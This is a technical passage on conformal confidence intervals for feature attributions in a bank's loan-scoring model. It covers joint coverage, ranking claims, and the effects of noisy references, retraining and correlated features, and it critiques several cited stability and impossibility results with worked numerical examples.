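An applicant usually reads all the scores together, so the coverage of the whole explanation also matters, and it can be much lower than the coverage of each feature. If a model has 20 features, each interval has 95% coverage and the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 intervals are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Errors are rarely independent, though. Joint coverage is 95% if all the misses fall on the same applicants, but zero if no applicant has more than one miss, because 20 × 5% = 100% of applicants then have one.

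The union bound removes this uncertainty by dividing the 5% error rate among the features. Each feature's interval may miss for only 0.25% of applicants, so it needs 99.75% coverage. The total error rate then cannot exceed 5%, however the errors are related. But 99.75% coverage requires at least 1/0.0025 − 1 = 399 calibration examples. With exactly 399, the threshold for each feature is its largest calibration error, so one unusual applicant can determine the width of every future interval for that feature.

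It is more economical to calibrate a single score for the whole explanation. Let φ̂ⱼ be the fast explainer's score for feature j, φⱼ the exact score and uⱼ the typical size of the error for that feature. The nonconformity score is the largest scaled error,

s = maxⱼ |φ̂ⱼ − φⱼ| / uⱼ.

The threshold q comes from these scores in the usual way, and the interval for feature j is φ̂ⱼ ± q·uⱼ. All the intervals are correct exactly when s is at most q, so the standard proof gives joint coverage of at least 95%. Each calibration applicant supplies one score, so 19 applicants are enough for this guarantee, but about one in seven calibration sets of that size would give coverage below 90%. With 399 applicants, coverage usually falls between 93% and 97%.

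In the loan model, multiplying typical errors of 1.5, 2 and 5 points by a threshold of 2 would give margins of 3, 4 and 10 points. If the fast scores are +14 for debt, +25 for missed payments and −3 for the job, the intervals are +11 to +17, +21 to +29 and −13 to +7. Each interval contains the corresponding exact score (+13, +26 and −3).

The uⱼ must come from data outside the calibration set, such as the explainer's errors on other applicants. A feature with a tiny uⱼ and an occasional large error can dominate the maximum and widen the intervals for every other feature. Setting a minimum value for uⱼ limits this widening.

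Joint coverage also lets the bank use completeness, which requires the exact scores to add up to 36. If the intervals for debt and missed payments are right, those two scores total between 32 and 46 points, so the job's score must lie between −10 and +4. This narrows the job's interval from 20 points to 14 without reducing joint coverage, because the new interval is right whenever all three original intervals are.

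The largest-error score doesn't remove the differences between groups, but the bank can also use it to calibrate the self-employed separately. It would then need at least 19 of them for an interval around every feature, compared with at least 399 under the union bound.

### Claims about which feature matters more

Most readers want to know which feature mattered most. If the intervals for missed payments and debt don't overlap, the feature with the higher interval has the higher attribution, unless at least one interval is wrong. If the bank chooses the two features in advance and uses separate 95% intervals, it would make a false claim about which is higher for at most 10% of applicants. With joint 95% intervals, the limit is 5%.

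Two features can sometimes be ranked even when their intervals overlap, because the errors may largely cancel in the difference between the scores. Suppose the fast scores are +22 for missed payments and +17 for debt, each with a margin of 4 points. The intervals, 18 to 26 and 13 to 21, overlap. But if the explainer tends to overestimate or underestimate both scores together, its error in the difference may be smaller. The bank can calibrate the difference directly. If the threshold for that error is 3 points, the interval for the difference runs from +2 to +8, and missed payments rank higher. If the errors tend to have opposite signs, the interval for the difference may be wider than either score's interval.

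These calculations assume that the bank chose the features before it saw the scores. In practice, an explanation often highlights the feature with the highest score, and that score tends to be too high. Suppose that 20 features all have an exact score of +10, and the fast explainer's errors are independent and normally distributed. Each feature's 95% interval is too high for 2.5% of applicants. The interval around the highest fast score contains +10 only if none of the 20 intervals is too high, which has a probability of 0.975²⁰, so coverage for the highlighted feature is about 60% rather than 95%.

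Joint intervals solve this problem because if all 20 are correct for 95% of applicants, the interval for any one feature is correct for at least 95%, however the bank selects it. Chandy and colleagues overlook the same effect when they select modalities. They choose up to q modalities with the highest upper limits and allow each limit an error rate of α/(2q). Their proof adds up the error rates of the selected modalities as though the selection did not depend on the data. With ten candidates, q = 1 and α = 5%, each lower limit fails with probability 2.5%, and modalities whose limits fail may be more likely to be selected. A safe bound must therefore add the error rates of all ten candidates, which gives 25%. Dividing the error rate by the number of candidates instead of the number selected would fix this step.

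A related problem arises when an analyst chooses the coverage level after seeing the intervals, for example by switching from 95% to 80% because the 95% intervals overlap. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) shows that this invalidates the usual guarantee and constructs sets that remain valid at all levels at once. In a simple version with n calibration examples, the user raises the level by √(log(2/δ) / (2n)), where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the increase is 4.3 percentage points, so the 80% interval would use the threshold at about 84.3%.

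If the applicant only needs to know the top feature, the bank can treat it as a label. For each calibration applicant, the bank finds the feature with the highest exact score and records the gap between that feature's fast score and the highest fast score. The gap is zero when the fast explainer picks the right feature. For a new applicant, the set contains every feature whose fast score is within the calibrated threshold of the highest. With fast scores of +22, +17 and −3, a threshold of 6 returns missed payments and debt, while 4 returns only missed payments. The set contains the true top feature for at least 95% of applicants, and 19 calibration examples are again enough for this guarantee.

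Even this guarantee is an average, and the applicants who receive a definite ranking are a selected group. Suppose that only 20% of applicants get a set with a single feature. All the misses could fall among them, and a quarter of the definite rankings would then be wrong. The bank can check this by defining a group in advance, such as applicants whose highest fast score leads by at least 6 points, and calibrating it separately. With 99 calibration applicants from that group, the threshold is zero if the fast explainer picked the wrong top feature for no more than four of them. The bank can then name a single feature for everyone in the group. If the explainer was wrong for more than four, the threshold is at least 6 points, and some or all of the group will get sets with two or more features.

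## What unstable attributions do to the guarantee

Suppose a rejected applicant asks for the same explanation twice, and missed payments score +26 the first time and +15 the second. The explainer may have drawn different random samples, the applicant may have corrected a small detail on the form, or the bank may have retrained its model or switched to another baseline. Even if none of this happened, newer applicants may differ from those in the calibration set in ways that make the errors larger. These changes affect a conformal interval in different ways.

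| What changes | Coverage of the stated target | Size of the sets | How the user can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws in the explainer | Holds if every run draws afresh | Grows with the noise | Run the explainer again |
| Small details of the input | Holds on average for ordinary inputs | Need not change | Explain nearby inputs |
| The model, through retraining | No guarantee for the new model | Stays the same until recalibration | Compute new references |
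| The explainer or baseline | Holds only for the target used in calibration | Need not change | Compute the other attribution |
| The population, after calibration | Can fall | Stays the same with a fixed threshold | Compute references for recent applicants |

### Noise in the references

A bank whose model has too many features for exact Shapley values may calibrate on a slow sampling estimate, which has errors of its own. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1. The fast explainer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the noise in the references has a standard deviation of 0.04. If the two are independent, their variances add, and the differences that the bank observes have a standard deviation of

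√(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

If the errors are also normally distributed, a 95% interval for the exact score needs a margin of 0.059, but calibrating on the noisy references gives about 0.098. This interval contains a new noisy reference 95% of the time and the exact score 99.9% of the time, so it is safe but two-thirds wider than necessary.

A weaker guarantee holds even if the errors are not normal, provided that the noise is independent of the fast explainer's error and equally likely to be positive or negative. When the exact score lies outside the interval, the noise moves the reference further out at least half the time, so the interval misses the reference in at least half of the cases where it misses the exact score. If the interval misses the reference for 5% of applicants, it therefore misses the exact score for at most 10%.

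Shared noise has the opposite effect. The fast explainer and the reference might both draw replacement values from the same small sample of past applicants. Suppose the fast score equals the noisy reference plus an independent error of 0.03. The bank then observes a spread of only 0.03, although the fast score's distance from the exact score has a standard deviation of 0.05. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the exact score 76% of the time. The bank can't detect this from the interval's width, but it can by running the reference again with a fresh sample, because the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057.

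### Separability between repeated runs

A user can also study an explainer's noise without any reference. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explainer many times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. The distance between two features with densities p and q is

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q),

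which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The attribution is *k-stable* if k is the largest number of top features among which every pair is at least a chosen distance apart. A single feature has no pair to compare, so k is always at least 1, and a value of 1 means that even the top feature is in doubt.

Suppose missed payments average +26 over many runs and debt averages +22, both with normal noise and a standard deviation of 2. For this case, Conti and colleagues derive the formula

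d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z),

where z is the gap divided by twice the standard deviation and Φ is the normal distribution function. Here z is 1 and d is 0.81.

The distance does not depend on how the two scores vary together. If they vary independently, debt ranks higher in about 8% of runs. If they rise and fall by the same amount, it never does. If one always gains what the other loses, which is plausible when the scores must add up to a fixed total, debt ranks higher in 16%. The distance is 0.81 in all three cases, so counting how often the order changes is more informative.

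Conti and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME (which fits a simple model to perturbed copies of the input), the counterfactual method DiCE and random scores. They ran each explainer 50 times on 50 test inputs from each of four datasets. For random forests, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's on every input from the Churn and Diabetes datasets, 96% of those from Mobile and 74% of those from Heart Disease.

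On Churn and Diabetes, SHAP's scores were practically identical from run to run, so its distances were all 1. An explainer with a fixed random seed would get the same distances however inaccurate it was. Calibration against an independent reference would give a repeatable but inaccurate explainer wide intervals, so it complements separability.

### Similar inputs with different explanations

Other researchers use "stability" to mean that similar inputs have similar explanations. The instability ratio in the proposed explanation certificates measures this kind of stability. According to Conti and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues object that a model may treat two similar inputs differently. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or internal representation.

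Suppose the bank's model adds 15 points of risk at the third missed payment, whatever the other features are. An applicant with three missed payments has an exact score of +26, and an otherwise identical applicant with two has +11. Intervals of +22 to +30 for the first applicant and +7 to +15 for the second are both correct, even though they don't overlap. An explainer that gave both applicants +18 would look more stable, but both scores would be wrong.

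Average coverage still holds despite these jumps in attribution, as long as the inputs come from the same population as the calibration set. As in a counterfactual search, the guarantee no longer applies when someone chooses an input because of its explanation, for example by adjusting their stated income until postcode drops out of the top three features.

### Retraining with correlated features

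Suppose two features in the data are almost identical, such as the income an applicant states and the income their employer reports. Both equal 1 for this applicant and 0 for the baseline. One model outputs the first feature and another outputs the second. They are equally accurate and give nearly the same predictions, but their exact attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

If the fast explainer is accurate to within 0.05, a narrow and valid set for the first model allows scores from 0.95 to 1.05 for stated income and from −0.05 to 0.05 for reported income. This set excludes the second model's explanation. Separate intervals covering both models would have to run from 0 to 1 for each feature, so they would not show which feature matters. The same problem occurred in the simulation with a correlation of 0.99.

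If retraining moves the bank from the first model to the second, the effect on coverage depends on the explainer. A regression model trained to imitate the first model's scores keeps returning roughly (1, 0), and coverage for this applicant's income features drops to zero. KernelSHAP evaluates the new model, so its scores move to about (0, 1). But its errors may be larger than before, so the old threshold no longer guarantees coverage. The intervals are equally narrow in both cases.

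Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared how retraining and sampling noise affect feature rankings on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. They ranked features by average absolute SHAP value and counted a pair as unstable if its order changed in more than 10% of repetitions. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable with 50 background examples and 4% with 200. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% were unstable. Better sampling would therefore have removed little of the disagreement between networks.

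Counting order changes can also exaggerate instability. In 50 XGBoost models trained on the same dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places 48% of the time, but their average importances were nearly tied, at 0.940 and 0.901. A swap between nearly tied features counts as much as a change in importances from (1, 0) to (0, 1), although only the second would alter most readers' understanding of the model. Some of the variation also came from differences in the test data between models. With a fixed test set, the share of unstable XGBoost pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

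Retraining with a new seed does not always reveal instability. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produces identical rankings for every seed when it uses all the rows and columns for each tree. When they fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable. A bank that uses all the rows and columns for each tree might see no instability until it updates its data.

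### The ranking impossibility

Caraker and colleagues claim that this conflict is unavoidable. According to their main theorem, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They define the three properties as follows.

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher attribution.
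- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if, for any two features, it places one above the other.

The attributions here are averages over a dataset, so the theorem concerns a feature's overall importance, not its score for one applicant. It also assumes that there are two models that rank some pair of features, j and k, in opposite orders.

Caraker and colleagues prove this by contradiction. A complete ranking places one of the two features above the other, say j above k, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. But the second model gives k the higher attribution, so faithfulness requires the opposite order.

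That last step also needs the assumption that j and k cannot each be above the other. Without it, a relation that places every feature above every other one satisfies all three definitions. A footnote adds the assumption for one of the two versions verified in the proof checker Lean.

Under this assumption, no ranking can be both faithful and stable, even if it is incomplete. Faithfulness to the first model requires ranking j above k, while faithfulness to the second requires ranking k above j, so a single ranking cannot be faithful to both. A tie is not faithful to either model under this definition. The preprint's slogan "pick two" is therefore wrong about the pair of faithfulness and stability.

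Under a weaker definition, a ranking is faithful if it never places one feature above another that has a higher attribution. Ties are then faithful, so a stable ranking can tie j and k without contradicting either model. Completeness rules out ties, so the contradiction requires all three properties: faithfulness, stability and completeness. The preprint's later results use a measure of unfaithfulness that treats ties the same way.

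With either definition, the theorem shows little more than that one list can't match two lists that disagree. The preprint makes the larger claim that only two families of methods exist: rankings of single models, which change with retraining, and averages over many models, which produce ties. Alphabetical order is a counterexample because it is complete and perfectly stable, yet contradicts half of the models when two features are interchangeable. Neither family allows this combination, and the proof dismisses such rules as suboptimal without placing them in a family.

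The proof does not apply to confidence intervals or other set-valued outputs, so it does not rule out conformal explanation sets. An interval can be valid for the bank's current model without being valid for every model the bank might have trained. But the bank can't present the order of the scores as a fact about all those models.

### How often rankings change

Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable feature pairs in a dataset of 32,581 LendingClub loans, even though one pair had a correlation of 0.86. One feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important than the other.

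It is less clear how large the difference must be. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the reversal rate is 48% in one of the preprint's experiments and 0% in another.

To see how common the problem is, the preprint surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. This increase partly reflects the criterion, because datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count. That pair may also consist of two features that hardly affect the predictions. The preprint suggests a true prevalence of 75% to 85%, but this estimate is unreliable because the preprint gives the survey's statistical power as 60% in one passage and 32% in another.

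A simulation in the preprint is closer to what an applicant experiences. It has 10,000 synthetic loan applications with five income features, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. The correlation among the income features is 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given depended on which of 25 models was used to explain the decision. This share would be lower if one income feature clearly dominated.

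### Other explainers and later applicants

Switching explainers can change the scores even when the model stays the same. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explainers on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the path from the baseline to the input (for methods that add up gradients along it), the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a neural network. Developers can sometimes settle the treatment of absent features in advance, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by training a model to treat masked tokens as missing information.

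As with two baselines, disagreement between explainers doesn't widen a conformal interval, so the bank can discover it only by computing both attributions.

A change in the population can reduce coverage even if the model, explainer and baseline stay the same. Suppose a recession brings in new kinds of applicants, and the fast explainer's errors, which are normally distributed, double in size. If the threshold is fixed, the intervals keep the same width, but they now cover 67% of exact scores instead of 95%.

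A fall this large is easy to detect when the target is the exact attribution. Among 30 recent applicants, the bank would expect about ten misses instead of one or two. At 17 minutes per applicant, this check takes about eight and a half hours on one processor. A fall from 95% to 90% is harder to detect, and the bank would need about 150 new references for an 80% chance of noticing it.

### Certifying stability directly

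Because a valid interval can accompany a fragile explanation, one response is to measure the fragility and put a guarantee on that. Jin and colleagues do this for explanations that select a set of features. If S is the selected set, its *stability rate* at radius r is

τᵣ = P( the model predicts the same class from S′ as from S ),

where S′ is drawn uniformly from all the sets that contain S and at most r further features. They call this *soft stability*. *Hard stability* requires τᵣ to be 1, so that no addition of up to r features changes the prediction.

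Photo A from the earlier counterexample keeps its class only with feature 1 alone or with all three features. If the explanation is feature 1 and r is 1, the possible sets are {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Only the first preserves the prediction, so the stability rate is 1/3. If r is 2, the full set is also possible and preserves the prediction, so the rate rises to 1/2. Revealing more features can therefore increase the rate.

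With many features, nobody can test every addition, but sampling gives an estimate with a known margin. Draw N sets independently and record 1 if the prediction survives and 0 if it changes. For values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that their average misses τᵣ by more than ε to

2 × exp(−2Nε²).

Setting this to a failure probability δ and solving for N gives

N = log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

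For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the number of samples required is log(20)/0.02, or about 150. Reducing the margin to 0.05 raises it to about 600. This number does not depend on r, the model or the number of features. Each sample takes one evaluation of the model, and the guarantee applies to the particular input without requiring calibration data or exchangeability.

Jin and colleagues also give a test that needs fewer samples when every sampled addition leaves the prediction unchanged. It takes log(δ)/log(1 − ε) samples, or 22 when δ and ε are both 0.1. If none of the 22 changes the prediction, the user can conclude with 90% confidence that at most 10% of all additions would. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but some additions could still change the prediction.

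Suppose an image has 196 patches, the explanation keeps 49, and adding one particular patch always changes the prediction. For r = 3, about 98% of the possible additions contain exactly three patches, and about 2% include that patch. If nothing else changes the prediction, the stability rate is about 98%. The explanation then passes the 22-sample test about 64% of the time, even though adding a single patch can change the prediction.

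The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 short texts from the TweetEval collection. They compared LIME, SHAP, two gradient methods and random selection, always keeping the top 25% of features. For images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all four attribution methods did better than random selection. For the language model RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart. The sampling method also gave useful guarantees for much larger additions than the earlier method of Xue and colleagues, which requires a modified classifier.

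Soft stability is about whether the prediction stays the same when more features become visible, not whether the attribution stays the same when the input changes. An explainer could return the left half of a photo on one run and the right half on the next, and both could have a stability rate of 99%. A high rate also doesn't bring a score closer to its exact Shapley value.

### The effect of smoothing

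Xue and colleagues' modified classifier averages the original model's outputs over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. It guarantees hard stability, but only up to a radius of 1/(2λ), which is one additional feature at λ = 0.5 and two at λ = 0.25. A smaller λ increases the radius but usually makes the classifier less accurate.

Jin and colleagues tested random selections of features on 200 images and 200 longer texts, and found that milder smoothing (λ ≥ 0.5) generally improves soft stability. The convolutional networks ResNet18 and ResNet50 improved most among the image models, and RoBERTa improved more than the vision transformer. The transformers lost accuracy more gradually than the ResNets, probably because their training includes random masking.

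The paper explains the improvement by writing the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, where a term counts only if its whole group is visible. Smoothing multiplies the term for k features by λᵏ. With λ = 0.5, the effect of one feature falls to half and a three-way interaction falls to an eighth. The paper's theorem states that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the stability rate by λ, so at λ = 0.5 a bound of 60% becomes 80%.

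The theorem holds the distance to the decision boundary fixed, but smoothing can change that distance. With λ = 0.5, smoothing averages photo A's probability for its original class over all eight sets in its table, which lowers it from 1 to 0.4. The smoothed model therefore predicts the other class. It makes the same prediction from feature 1 alone and after any features are added, so the stability rate rises from 1/3 to 1 even though the prediction has changed. Anyone who adopts a smoothed model has to check its accuracy and recalibrate its explanations.

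### Recalibrating, averaging and grouping

When the bank recalibrates after retraining, it can reuse the same calibration applicants if they still resemble current applicants and it did not use them to train the new model or the fast explainer.

Averaging several runs makes noisy references more accurate. In the earlier example, averaging four independent runs cuts the reference noise from 0.04 to 0.02 and the observed spread from 0.05 to 0.036. Sixteen runs reduce the spread only to 0.032, because the fast explainer's error of 0.03 remains. The bank can average runs of the fast explainer too, but it must use the same number of runs for calibration and for new applicants. If it calibrated on averages of ten runs and used a single run for each applicant, the intervals would be too narrow.

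Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over models, but this changes the target. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which describes neither model. Because Shapley values are additive, this average is the exact attribution for a model that averages the two models' predictions. A bank that makes decisions with that combined model can use the average as its explanation. Caraker and colleagues leave the deployed model unchanged, so their average shows what such models tend to rely on and may not explain why the deployed model rejected this applicant.

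The number of models needed also depends on how close the features' attributions are. By their formula, an average ranks a pair correctly 95% of the time if it includes 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average gap between the two features' attributions and σ is the gap's standard deviation across models. For the two tumour measurements, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which requires about 120 models. They report no reversals with averages of 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so every average presumably included the same models and gave the same ranking.

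Grouping correlated features avoids the need to rank them. The attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the pair a total of 1, so a narrow interval for the total can be valid for both models. Treating each group as a single player also saves computation, since combining 20 features into ten pairs reduces the number of sets from about a million to 1,024. A group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores when the members interact with features outside the group, so the bank should calibrate whichever one it reports. Grouping can also hide from an auditor which of two features, such as postcode and income, the deployed model uses.

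To find unstable pairs, Caraker and colleagues train several models and divide the average difference between two features by its standard error. They treat the order as reliable if the result is at least 1.96. But this tests whether the average difference is zero, not whether the next model will show the same order. Suppose missed payments lead debt by 2 points on average across 25 models, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error is 1 and the result is 2, so the pair passes. If the differences are normally distributed, about 34% of models still put debt first. Counting the reversals among the 25 models is more useful.

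The bank should report the set's size, coverage, target and baseline, and report the effect of retraining separately. It could tell the applicant that the attribution for missed payments is between +22 and +30 in the current model, with 95% coverage, and that it ranged from +11 to +34 across 20 retrained models. The second range has no coverage guarantee, but without it the applicant could mistake the first, which describes only one model, for a stable fact about their finances.
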